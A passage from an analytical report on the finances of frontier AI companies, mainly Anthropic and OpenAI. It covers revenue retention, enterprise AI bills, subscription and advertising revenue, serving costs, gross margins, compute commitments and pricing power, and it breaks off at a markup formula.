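Lorica attributes the 900% to customers who started small. A firm that tries Claude Code with ten of its 100 developers and then expands to 90 has 900% retention, even if spending per developer stays the same. The following year, only ten developers remain, so adding users can bring retention to at most 111%. Any further growth has to come from developers doing more or longer tasks.

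The 900% also depends on six exceptional months. Anthropic's total revenue grew by 132% in the first quarter of 2026 and 144% in the second, but by only 47% in the third. In dollars, revenue rose by about $5.4 billion in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion in the second. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) calculates from the filing that this was the first quarter on record with a smaller dollar increase than the quarter before.

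If revenue grew 47% a quarter, it would multiply by 4.7 in a year. At 9% a month, roughly the pace that Sacra's October estimate implies, it would multiply by 2.8. Because some of that growth would come from new customers, retention is likely to fall below 470%, and perhaps below 280%, by late 2027, once the comparison no longer includes the first half of 2026.

Large accounts' spending cannot keep growing at the past year's rate for many more years, because the market is too small. At the third quarter's pace, these accounts were spending about $50 billion a year. A ninefold rise would take that to $450 billion, almost a third of what businesses outside China now spend on enterprise software. A second ninefold rise would take it to about $4 trillion, nearly three times the size of that market. Anthropic expects its own growth to slow, possibly significantly, according to an *AI* newsletter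 by Parekh (2026).

### Accounts above $1 million

The number of Anthropic customers spending at an annual rate above $1 million doubled from about 500 to 1,000 between February and early April 2026, roughly as fast as the company's revenue run rate grew.

The number of accounts spending more than $1 million a year rises quickly when many customers are just below that threshold. If every account doubled its spending, all those between $500,000 and $1 million would pass it. About 10,000 accounts now spend between $100,000 and $1 million, so the number above $1 million could keep rising quickly even if growth per account slows sharply.

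### The reaction against AI bills

As their AI bills grew, companies began to complain. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, from around the start of June 2026, an early investor in Anthropic said companies were realizing how much they were spending on Claude. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far."

Business accounts grow partly because no one person decides the size of a metered bill. Each developer chooses how many tasks to delegate, and the finance department may not see the total until the end of the month. Lauricella describes companies whose spending went from almost nothing to $10 million because of what individual developers were doing. Rolfes mentions a very large bill at Uber, but says only that it "supposedly" happened.

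In the most extreme story, an AI consultant told Axios that a client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. That sum would equal about 13% of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter and would pay for roughly 300 million of the bug fixes priced above. Anthropic's accounts don't rule it out. Every customer supplied less than 10% of nine-month revenue, but a customer could spend that much in one month and still stay below that share. However, the story is second-hand and the client is unnamed, so it is hard to believe without more evidence.

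Firms can prevent such surprises with token budgets, which limit how much each employee or team may use. If the insurer set a $250 monthly limit, each developer could delegate about seven jobs a day instead of ten, and the bill would fall by 27%. A budget can also encourage developers to use cheaper models for simple jobs. Rolfes expects Anthropic to move towards charging for each completed task, which would make costs easier to predict.

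Some customers have reduced their use. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* notes that some organisations had already pulled back from Claude Code because of its cost, but doesn't name them. It advises buyers to resist long contracts and connect their usage to measurable results. Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, shifted much of its spending to OpenAI because Anthropic had launched a competing legal product, not because of the size of its bill, according to Forbes reporting that Sacra cites.

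These complaints would matter most if they reduced revenue, but that is hard to establish. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply after the press reported them. If the second quarter's growth of 144% had continued, third-quarter revenue would have been about $28 billion, $11 billion more than it was. Price cuts account for $600 million, only about a twentieth of the shortfall. Nearly all of the rest must reflect slower growth in usage.

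Budgets are only one possible reason for that. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) blames stronger competition from OpenAI, Claude models that users disliked, and perhaps a seasonal dip in demand. Armstrong adds that Anthropic cut off customers who had broken its rules in August and September. Customers were still spending 47% more than in the previous quarter, so any cutbacks were much smaller than the growth elsewhere.

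Businesses could still cut back quickly, since much of Anthropic's revenue isn't under contract, and decreases in the four factors would compound just as increases do. If a firm cut its users, tasks per user and tokens per task by 20% each, its bill would fall by almost half.

### What buyers get for their money

Businesses will pay large AI bills if AI increases their profits, but surveys suggest that most haven't yet seen an increase. *The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit. That share hadn't grown since the previous survey, although spending on AI had risen greatly.

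Axios also reports that the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI. Bain concluded that "the value didn't arrive", and 40% of the companies reported cost savings below 10%.

The 5% savings in Bain's survey are less discouraging than Bain's conclusion. They could be an excellent or a terrible return, depending on how much a firm spends on AI, and the survey result doesn't show which. Cost savings also leave out the benefit to a firm that keeps all its developers and builds more software.

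McKinsey's result is harder to dismiss because profit should include every kind of benefit. However, the survey counts companies, and a small number of them account for most AI spending. The 11,900 accounts that provide most of Anthropic's revenue could be earning good returns even if the typical company, which spends little, sees no benefit. Testing this would require comparing individual companies' AI spending with their results.

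Individual success stories don't fill this gap. According to Sacra, the accounting and consulting firm PwC cut an insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. But PwC sells Claude-based services, so it has a reason to publicise its best results. We also can't tell from the shorter process how much money the insurer saved.

Anthropic's filing offers better evidence that bills aren't yet a serious burden, at least for the biggest companies. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) reports that the Fortune 500 companies that pay Anthropic $100,000 or more a year spent less than 0.1% of their total expenses on it in the third quarter. For a company with $20 billion in annual expenses, that would be less than $20 million a year. If Claude reduced that company's other costs by 1%, the company would save about $200 million, at least ten times what it paid.

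This leaves plenty of room for spending to grow, but the statement covers only about 2% of Anthropic's large accounts. It also compares the AI bill with a company's total spending, from wages to raw materials, while the manager who approves the bill may compare it with a much smaller software budget. A software company that spends $1,500 a month on AI for each developer could have a bill equal to 9% of its developers' pay, which gives it much more reason to look for savings than a supermarket chain has.

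## What consumers contribute: subscriptions, free users and advertising

Consumers bring OpenAI about $24 billion a year. More than 90% of that comes from the roughly 7% of ChatGPT's users who pay for their own subscriptions. About 1.1 billion others use ChatGPT without paying, and advertising earns OpenAI less than $3 a year from each of them.

### Revenue from subscribers and free users

The profit of a consumer AI business comes from a short sum:

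profit = (weekly users × share who pay × price) + (free users × advertising revenue per free user) − cost of serving everyone

ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap*. In early December OpenAI announced that it had more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one user in twelve. That total includes business plans, while the 50 million reported in February did not, according to Faisal's (2026) *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*. Adding the more than 9 million paying business users that DoNews reported for February, in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, brings the earlier figure to about 59 million, so the increase since then was about 70%.

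OpenAI hasn't said how many of the 100 million are individuals. If individual and business subscriptions grew at the same rate, about 85 million are individuals.

In late September, consumers accounted for about $24 billion of OpenAI's $50 billion revenue run rate, and the total hardly moved in the next two months. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, the chief financial officer, said advertising was running at $2 billion a year before the holiday shopping season. If OpenAI counts advertising as consumer revenue, subscriptions bring in the other $22 billion or so.

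| | People | Revenue per person, per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual subscribers | About 85 million | About $260 | About $22 billion |
| Free users | About 1.1 billion | About $1.80 | About $2 billion |

The average subscriber pays about $22 a month, slightly more than the $20 price of ChatGPT Plus. OpenAI also sells cheaper plans, so subscribers on expensive plans must be raising the average. If 40 in every 100 subscribers paid $8 a month (an invented price) and 54 paid $20, the other six would have to pay about $127 each and would supply over a third of subscription revenue.

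One subscriber brings in as much revenue as 140 free users. If another 1% of ChatGPT's users began paying the average price, OpenAI would gain $3.1 billion a year, more than its advertising business earns. But people who haven't subscribed by now would probably choose a cheap plan, and at $8 a month they would add about $1.2 billion a year.

### Light and heavy users on a flat fee

Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe every Sunday may pay $20 a month for a few cents' worth of computing. That's very profitable, but the revenue can't grow with use, because they would still pay $20 if they asked for a recipe every day.

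Heavy users, by contrast, can cost more to serve than they pay. Suppose a self-employed programmer on a $20 Claude plan delegates as many bug fixes as each of the insurer's developers, which would cost $343 a month at API prices. Even if serving the requests costs Anthropic only half the API price, it would spend about $172 a month and lose $152, about as much as it makes from eight subscribers who ask for recipes.

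Usage limits stop the programmer long before that. On Anthropic's $100 and $200 plans, the weekly allowance rises in proportion to the price, so the three plans in effect charge for usage in very large increments. Anthropic and OpenAI also sell credits for use beyond a plan's allowance, so subscribers pay for that extra use according to how much they consume.

Limits also let a company change what subscribers pay per task without changing the subscription fee. When OpenAI corrected its billing mistake in November, subscribers using the Astra model reached their limits 40% faster. They could do 29% less work for the same $20, so each task cost 40% more.

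In September, OpenAI introduced a still more expensive plan at $500 a month, 25 times the price of Plus. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reported the plan alongside Dots, a new personal agent. The plan is the top tier of ChatGPT Pro, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI introduces dot personal agents, ChatGPT collaboration tools at developers day*.

Agents like OpenAI's Dots make flat fees riskier. A person can only type so many questions in a day, which limits the cost of serving a chat subscription, but Dots keeps working while its owner is away. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives examples such as watching several websites for a suitable apartment and noticing when a recently bought television goes on sale. OpenAI at first offered Dots only to paying users, and extended it to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December.

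Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI’s new pricing tiers highlight compute bottleneck*, sees the September tiers as a sign that OpenAI is short of computing capacity. If he is right, usage limits don't prove that OpenAI loses money on heavy subscribers. A company with too few chips might restrict even profitable use, because another customer would pay more for the same capacity.

### How fast consumer revenue is growing

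Consumer spending has also grown quickly, which is the best argument for consumers' importance. Mills reported that this spending rose by more in the third quarter of 2026 than in all of 2025.

OpenAI's annualized consumer revenue probably grew by somewhat less than $8 billion over the quarter. The company's total run rate was about $29 billion at the start of July. Business revenue more than doubled over the quarter to about $26 billion, so it must have started below $13 billion, which leaves at least $16 billion from consumers. By the end of September, consumer revenue was $24 billion, up to 50% more.

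New subscribers probably account for less than half of that. If subscriptions grew steadily between February and December, they rose by about 19% per quarter. Either sign-ups were unusually strong in the summer, or existing subscribers spent more by moving to more expensive plans and buying credits. Advertising also contributed, but at most about $1 billion or $2 billion.

This growth stalled in the autumn, and user numbers followed a similar path. In *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, 문 (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 900 million in February 2026, then needed another five months to reach a billion, and blames competition from Google and Anthropic for the delay. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) notes that OpenAI had hoped to get there by early 2026. After reaching a billion, ChatGPT gained 200 million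 users in August and September, but OpenAI was still giving the figure as 1.2 billion in early December.

### Whether advertising can pay for free users

OpenAI's advertising business reached a $1 billion run rate in under 200 days, with tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI presents advertising as a way to keep a free version of ChatGPT available. It also argues that people come to ChatGPT with a specific goal, such as choosing software or planning a renovation. Advertisers should pay more to reach people who are about to buy something than people who are browsing casually.

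The run rate had doubled to $2 billion by the start of the holiday season, and Friar put it at $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. The $3 billion figure is the least reliable because it projects a full year's revenue from one of the busiest shopping periods. Actual advertising revenue for 2026 will probably be less than $1 billion, since the business was small until the summer. OpenAI expects total revenue of about $35 billion for the year.

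Some of the early spending may also have been experimental. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that days before OpenAI announced the first billion, advertising agencies were complaining on LinkedIn that the ads weren't producing results. The run rate has at least doubled since then, so enough advertisers must have been satisfied, or curious, to keep it rising.

Advertising revenue of $2 billion a year works out to about 15 cents a month for each free user. There is no public breakdown of what a free user costs to serve, but OpenAI's API prices give a rough idea of what 15 cents can buy. Suppose a typical exchange uses 2,000 input tokens, including the earlier conversation, and 400 output tokens.

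| Model | Cost of one exchange at API prices | Exchanges that 15 cents pays for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.04 cents | 375 a month, or about 12 a day |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8 cents | 19 a month |

Advertising could already pay for a fairly generous free service on a small model, but not on a strong one. Running the models presumably costs less than the API price, which would help, but images, long documents and agents would raise the cost.

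Advertising revenue per free user would have to grow about elevenfold to match what OpenAI earns from subscriptions. For now, advertising is better seen as a way to help offset the cost of serving free users.

### Free assistants from Anthropic, Google and Meta

Rijo reports that Anthropic has never sold an advertisement and that its stock market filing gives no sign that it plans to. It gives up very little revenue as a result. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 5.4% of American internet users would use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT and 27.4% for Gemini. If the ratio between Claude and ChatGPT were the same worldwide, Claude would have about 177 million users. At $1.80 each, advertising to all of them would bring in roughly $320 million a year, or 0.4% of Anthropic's estimated run rate.

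Anthropic also needs the money less, because it has fewer free users to support and doesn't give them its Opus or Fable models. OpenAI couldn't easily copy this approach, because it already has over a billion free users and must either find a way to pay for them or risk losing them to another free assistant.

Users who leave ChatGPT would most likely go to Google. Google runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses, so it can offer Gemini for free even at a loss. A free Gemini may also protect Google's other income by keeping people from taking their searches to ChatGPT. OpenAI has no older business of that kind to draw on.

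Meta has a third way to pay for a free assistant. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has said that Meta will take a cut of the transactions carried out by Muse, its free consumer agent. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) contrasts this with Dots, which only subscribers can use. If Muse turns out to be nearly as good as Dots, OpenAI will find it harder to persuade people to pay $20 a month for an agent, let alone $500.

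### From personal use to workplace purchases

A large consumer audience could also help a company sell to businesses. Someone who likes ChatGPT at home may ask their employer to buy it, and an employer may prefer a product its staff already know how to use. OpenAI had more than two million business customers by the end of July, according to 문. Many of the smaller ones may have started with an owner's or employee's personal account.

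Home and work use overlap. Emarketer found that more than 60% of Americans who use AI say they use it for work, but that doesn't show whether they started at home or at work. Some people must have first used ChatGPT at work and then started using it at home.

Anthropic's success with businesses suggests that personal use is not the main route to business sales. If it were, OpenAI should have been far ahead from the start. ChatGPT reaches almost seven times as many American internet users as Claude, which Emarketer analyst Nate Elliott told MediaPost is "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform." Yet businesses appear to spend at least as much on Claude, even after adjusting for differences in the two companies' accounting.

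Personal use may still matter when the users can influence what their employers buy. A programmer who tries Claude Code on a weekend project can bring it to a team that spends $200,000 a year, while a hundred people who ask for recipes may never influence a purchase at work. This would explain how a small audience of developers could be worth more to Anthropic than a huge general audience has been to OpenAI, but I know of no survey that has tracked whether people's personal plans lead to contracts with their employers.

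### How hard the audience is to copy

In *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Thompson (2026) and Brockman discussed in September whether having a billion users was a disadvantage. According to 卜's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*, Brockman called these users an investment that would become more valuable as models improved. He said that about a third of Americans use ChatGPT every week and that 300 million people a week ask it about their health. He wants OpenAI to build one system for both consumers and businesses, so that work on either helps the other.

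Size alone gives OpenAI limited protection, because ChatGPT users can quickly try a rival's free version. ChatGPT gained its first billion users in three years and eight months, which shows how quickly people will adopt a new assistant. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users weeks later, though its audience is probably still smaller because monthly counts include people who visit only once in four weeks.

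Agents could make people less willing to switch services. Dots learns its owner's preferences and takes on continuing tasks, so someone who moved to Muse would have to teach it those preferences and set up the tasks again. That gives OpenAI a better reason to value its audience than its size. It's too early to tell whether Dots will keep people from leaving, since most Plus subscribers have only just received it.

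Brockman also conceded that people who use ChatGPT as a replacement for a search engine may not notice when the model becomes more intelligent. That is awkward for a company that spends billions on better models, because users who can't see the improvement have little reason to pay for it. A programmer, by contrast, can see immediately when an agent fixes more bugs at the first attempt.

### Brockman's memo on revenue and users

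On 3 December, Brockman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace the number of users as the company's main measure. Bloomberg first reported the memo, according to *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026). Brockman wrote that OpenAI would face more scrutiny of its business figures as a public company, which it expects to become in 2027. The Wall Street Journal's report on OpenAI's stalled revenue appeared the same day.

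Time-discounted revenue is future revenue converted into its value today, as 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026) explains:

value today = future revenue ÷ (1 + discount rate)^years

At a hypothetical discount rate of 20% a year, $100 million of revenue due in six months is worth about $91 million today, and the same amount due in two years is worth about $69 million. Press accounts of the memo don't give OpenAI's discount rate.

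Brockman also told staff that most projects should aim for results in about six months, because two years is "an eternity in AI". Ordinary discounting would produce a much weaker preference for quick results. OpenAI would need an annual discount rate above 59% to choose $100 million in six months over $200 million in two years. Brockman allowed exceptions for long-term work such as drug development, and for keeping OpenAI's reasoning models among the best available.

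The new measure counts revenue but not cost. A project that brings in $100 million and uses $120 million of computing would score higher than one that brings in $80 million and uses $20 million. Brockman partly addressed this by arguing that more efficient use of computing would free capacity for work that earns money. *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him describing revenue as "driven by efficiency".

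Brockman called weekly users a "proxy metric" that needs a second step to become revenue. A free user brings in about $1.80 a year from advertising, while a 1% chance that they become an average subscriber adds more, an expected $2.60 a year. OpenAI therefore has good reason to keep attracting free users even if it cares only about revenue, and a person familiar with its plans told Bloomberg that it still intends to add more of them.

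Free users will wait longer for some new capabilities. According to *When the growth story becomes a revenue story (OpenAI)* (Neely, 2026), OpenAI will keep its free and cheap plans, but Brockman wrote that it would sometimes build new capabilities for paying customers "before we can bring it to everyone." OpenAI had already done this with Dots, which it launched for subscribers in September. Altman told reporters at the time to expect a mass-market product "for billions of people someday", but gave no date.

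## What it costs to serve customers, and who bears the risk

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent about 15 cents of each dollar of revenue on answering customers' requests. It still made an operating loss, because it spent far more on developing new models. It has also promised to pay for about $895 billion of computing over the next two decades, while many of its customers can stop buying immediately.

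### What a token costs to produce

AI models run on specialised chips, and most of a token's cost is the chip time it uses. Output takes longer than input, as PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value Not Price* (2026) explains. The chips process a whole prompt in one parallel pass but generate the answer one token at a time. For each new token, they must read the entire model and a growing record of the conversation from high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, scarce and expensive.

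Batching spreads this cost across many customers. Once the chips have read the model from memory, they can use it to produce the next token for all of them at once.

cost per token = hourly cost of the machine ÷ (tokens per busy hour × share of time busy)

Suppose a machine with eight chips costs $24 an hour, including power. All the figures in this table are invented.

| | Cost per hour | Tokens per second | Time busy | Cost per million output tokens |
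|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, one customer at a time | $24 | 50 | 100% | $133 |
| Large model, 100 customers at once | $24 | 3,000 | 100% | $2.22 |
| The same, idle half the time | $24 | 3,000 | 50% | $4.44 |
| Small model on two chips, idle half the time | $6 | 3,000 | 50% | $1.11 |

Without batching, these tokens would cost more than six times the $20 that Anthropic charges for a million output tokens on Opus 5.5. But batches can't grow forever, because every conversation needs its own space in memory and batching slows the output. Each of the 100 customers gets 30 tokens a second instead of 50.

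Idle time doubles the cost in the third row because the company pays for the machine whether or not anyone is using it. A company needs enough machines for its busiest hour, so some are barely used at night. This is probably why Anthropic halves its price for customers who can wait.

Caching lowers the cost of input, because the chips don't have to process a stored document again for each request.

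Electricity is a small part of the cost of serving customers. In *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书*, 许 reports that staff at SemiAnalysis, a chip and data-centre research firm, discussed Anthropic's filing and put its revenue from each megawatt of capacity that serves customers at more than $60 million, up from about $16 million last year. If that is annual revenue and power costs $80 per megawatt-hour (a hypothetical price), electricity costs about 1% of that revenue. Equipment costs much more, with chips and other gear making up around 80% of the cost of a data centre, according to Tully (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*.

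### Serving customers and training new models

A company can profit on every answer and still lose money. Suppose it spends $2 billion training a model. The model is on sale for one year, brings in $5 billion and costs $1 billion to serve, so it earns a profit of $2 billion over its life. But if the company spends $6 billion that year on training a successor, it reports a loss of $2 billion for the year.

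If Anthropic stopped training, it could keep the $4 billion left after serving costs, but probably not for long. Jordan Nanos of SemiAnalysis reads the filing as showing that about 80% of the company's third-quarter revenue came from models released since April. Because customers move to new models this quickly, training is more like a running cost than a one-time investment.

In the first half of 2026, the direct cost of serving Anthropic's customers was $2.4 billion, according to Kahn. Its total compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) confirms. So at least $6.5 billion, nearly three quarters, went on training, research and other uses. (Kahn gives a higher figure, $9.7 billion, for research computing. That is more than the company's whole computing expense, so it probably includes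 other research costs.)

### Revenue per dollar of computing

Anthropic divides its revenue by its compute and infrastructure expense and calls the result "compute efficiency". The ratio was about 0.4 in early 2025, according to Lorica, and just under 0.7 in the last quarter of that year. It reached about 1.4 in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.08 in the second, then fell to 1.72 in the third.

| Billions of dollars | Second quarter | Third quarter |
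|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| All other operating costs | 5.0 | 7.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | 1.0 | −0.6 |

Computing took about 80% of the revenue Anthropic added between the two quarters. Rijo reports that the company blames its $567 million loss mainly on the $5.0 billion it spent on computing under short-term contracts, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations. The donation charges used no cash, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

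The higher price of short-term capacity could explain the whole fall in the ratio. If Anthropic paid 50% more for short-term capacity than it would have under long contracts, the premium cost it about $1.7 billion, so signing too few long contracts is expensive too. Without the premium, the ratio would have been 2.07, almost the same as in the second quarter.

A ratio of 1.72 means that computing of every kind, including training, took 58 cents of each dollar of revenue. This differs from gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers. If Anthropic halved its spending on training, the ratio would jump, but each answer would cost as much to produce as before.

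### Estimates of Anthropic's gross margin

Estimates range from 41% to about 90%, largely because they subtract different costs.

| Source | Estimate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated from Kahn's figures | 85% | Revenue minus serving costs, first half of 2026 |
| SemiAnalysis, inference margin | 85% | Revenue minus serving costs |
| SemiAnalysis, incremental margin | About 90% | Extra revenue minus extra serving costs |
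| SemiAnalysis, compute margin | 41% | Apparently, revenue minus all computing |
| PitchBook | About 44% | Gross margin for the second quarter, inferred from computing data |
| Futurum Group | Roughly 50% | Gross margin, from projections shown to investors by June |

SemiAnalysis's 90% margin on additional sales is easy to reproduce. Kahn reports that serving costs rose 135% in a year, so they were about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, when revenue was $1.16 billion. Revenue then grew by $15.1 billion and serving costs by only $1.4 billion, a 91% margin on the added revenue. The overall margin rose from about 12% to 85%.

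PitchBook made its estimate before Anthropic published its accounts. Subtracting all computing costs from second-quarter revenue leaves 52%, much closer than 85% to PitchBook's 44%, so PitchBook's computing data may have included some training. Futurum Group described projections in which gross margin reached 77% only in 2028. Either Anthropic improved much faster than it had told investors to expect, or the projections counted more costs.

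The 85% margin may make serving customers look more profitable than it is. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces, which keep a cut. If Anthropic records that cut as a selling expense, the 85% leaves it out. A hypothetical 20% cut would have come to about $1.6 billion in the first half, and counting it would lower the margin to 76%. The margin also depends on how Anthropic divides the cost of idle machines between serving and research. Even so, serving costs would have to be more than three times as high to bring the margin down to 50%.

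### OpenAI's losses

OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The costs include a share of revenue that OpenAI pays to Microsoft. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8 billion that year on revenue of $4.6 billion. Anthropic therefore lost slightly more per dollar of revenue than OpenAI did.

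| Loss per dollar of revenue | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About $1.70 | $1.60 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $0.35 | $1.22 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $0.03 | Not public |

OpenAI's first-quarter loss of $1.22 per dollar of revenue comes from TensorFeed, an AI news site that relies on numbers circulating among bankers. TensorFeed also reports projections that OpenAI will have a net loss of $14 billion to $17 billion in 2026 and no positive cash flow before 2030. This is weak sourcing for such important numbers. The site's figure of $5.7 billion for OpenAI's first-quarter revenue fits the company's later quarters and its forecast of $35 billion for the year. But at that revenue, the reported loss rate means OpenAI lost about $7 billion in the first quarter. To finish the year within the projected range, it would have to lose only 24 to 34 cents per dollar of revenue from April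 to December, and its revenue stalled in October.

Free users are one reason for OpenAI's higher costs, and serving them reduces its margin, according to the SemiAnalysis discussion. Muppidi reports in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* that OpenAI's cloud server costs had grown faster than its revenue. Anthropic's margin also warrants caution, because the company misjudged its serving costs and missed its gross margin forecast.

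### Long contracts for computing, short ones for sales

Data centres take years to build, and their builders want customers to commit in advance. Anthropic's commitments were $518 billion in a draft filing from June, according to Deutscher, and $895.4 billion by November. Sacra gives the due dates.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
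| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | About $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $448 billion | About $30 billion |

Anthropic spent on computing at an annual rate of about $39 billion in the third quarter. Its bill for the next twelve months is 77% higher, and the average annual bill for the following three years is almost three times as high.

Customers have promised Anthropic far less. Its remaining performance obligations, meaning contracted sales it hasn't yet recorded as revenue, were $13.8 billion at the end of September. If a bank commits to spend $12 million over two years and has used $3 million, the other $9 million counts toward this total. The $13.8 billion is less than one quarter's sales and would cover about a fifth of the computing bill for the next twelve months. It had grown 28% since June, more slowly than revenue, even though Anthropic was offering cheaper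 tokens to customers who would commit.

Customers may stay even when little of a company's revenue is under contract. Electricity companies also sell most of their product without asking households to commit to how much they will use. But a software company can send its requests to another model more easily than a household can do without electricity.

### When demand falls 30% short

Suppose a company expects $100 billion in revenue next year and commits to spending $60 billion on computing. It also expects to pay cloud resellers 10% of its revenue and to spend $15 billion on staff and other expenses.

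| Billions of dollars | Plan | Revenue 30% lower | Revenue 30% lower, a quarter of computing cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Computing | 60 | 60 | 48.8 |
| Resellers' cut | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Staff and other costs | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Profit or loss | 15 | −12 | −0.8 |

The shortfall turns a $15 billion profit into a $12 billion loss because the resellers' cut is the only cost that falls with sales. A shortfall of about 17% would eliminate the profit. That is realistic, since OpenAI's run rate in November was nearly 20% below its forecast.

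In the last column, the company can cancel a quarter of its computing on 90 days' notice and gives that notice on the first day of the year. It saves nine months of payments for that computing, or $11.25 billion. In practice it would discover the problem later and save less.

The company could instead keep that capacity and rent it to someone else. If it recovered 60% of what it pays, it would receive $9 billion and lose $3 billion over the year.

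Neither remedy works if the shortfall comes from lower prices. If the company sells as many tokens as planned but has to charge 30% less, it gets the same $70 billion, and its machines are fully occupied. Anthropic warns in its filing that it may have to cut prices, as Kahn notes.

### Cash, cancellation and resale

Anthropic's main protection is cash. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including $14.8 billion it could borrow. Most of this is investors' money that it hasn't needed to spend. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in the first nine months of 2026, and Tully expects its share sale to raise another $100 billion.

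If Anthropic's revenue leveled off at $80 billion a year, its other costs stayed at about $23 billion, and it paid for all the computing it has reserved but no more, it would lose about $12 billion over the next twelve months and $59 billion a year after that. Without the share sale, its present funds would last until around the start of 2030. To cover its costs after the first year, it would need revenue of about $139 billion a year. If revenue instead kept growing at 9% a month, roughly its recent pace, it would reach that level in under seven months.

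Jeremie Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic's commitments are manageable. He compares its $500 billion of commitments and $80 billion run rate with OpenAI's earlier position, when OpenAI had $1.4 trillion of commitments and a run rate of only $20 billion. The later total of $895 billion raises Anthropic's commitments from six to 11 times its run rate. OpenAI's are about 23 times its run rate if TensorFeed's total of $1.15 trillion is correct. Ontiveros also expects Anthropic's revenue to reach several hundred billion dollars next year. That would require growth to speed up again, because growth of 9% a month would produce only about $165 billion in 2027.

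吕 (2026), in *Anthropic更新招股书*, reports that about $213.8 billion of the total, or 24%, is in contracts that carry termination rights or depend on conditions that haven't yet been met. Those conditions include a partner raising the money for a data centre, finishing it and getting regulators' approval. They protect Anthropic from paying for a data centre that never opens, but wouldn't necessarily help if its customers left.

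Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, is much more flexible. According to SpaceX's stock market filing, quoted in Willison (2026), the price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can leave on 90 days' notice. The payments from October 2026 onward add up to $40 billion, but Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion. SpaceX could also take the capacity back just when Anthropic needed it.

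The same agreement shows that an AI developer can sell computing capacity to a competitor. Anthropic might do this too, if its contracts allow it. It could probably find buyers now because capacity is scarce, and that scarcity also helps support token prices. Finding buyers would be harder if demand for AI fell everywhere, because other companies would be trying to rent out their spare capacity at the same time.

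### Suppliers and lenders

Anthropic's suppliers carry some of the risk. Lenders are wary of financing equipment for a young company, so Broadcom and Google have agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Anthropic or Fluidstack, a data-centre company, stops paying. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute* explains that these guarantees make the loans cheaper without requiring Broadcom or Google to supply the money. Both companies benefit when customers use more TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs with Broadcom.

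Anthropic is now taking on more of the equipment risk itself. Tully reports that the company has begun buying chips for some data centres run by other companies. It can't return those chips if demand falls.

Amazon invested $8.0 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 and has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It has also agreed to a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon delivers computing capacity. If Anthropic couldn't pay its bills, Amazon could lose revenue from a large customer, money it had lent and much of the value of its shares.

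## What pricing power is and how much these companies have

Pricing power is the ability to keep prices above the cost of supplying one more unit without losing so many sales that profit falls. Frontier AI companies have a good deal of it for their newest models and for urgent work, but very little for jobs that an older or smaller model can do. Their margins also come partly from a shortage of computing capacity, and customers would pay less if capacity were plentiful.

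### The markup formula

Economists relate a company's best price to its customers' willingness to leave:

(P − MC) / P = 1 / |ε|

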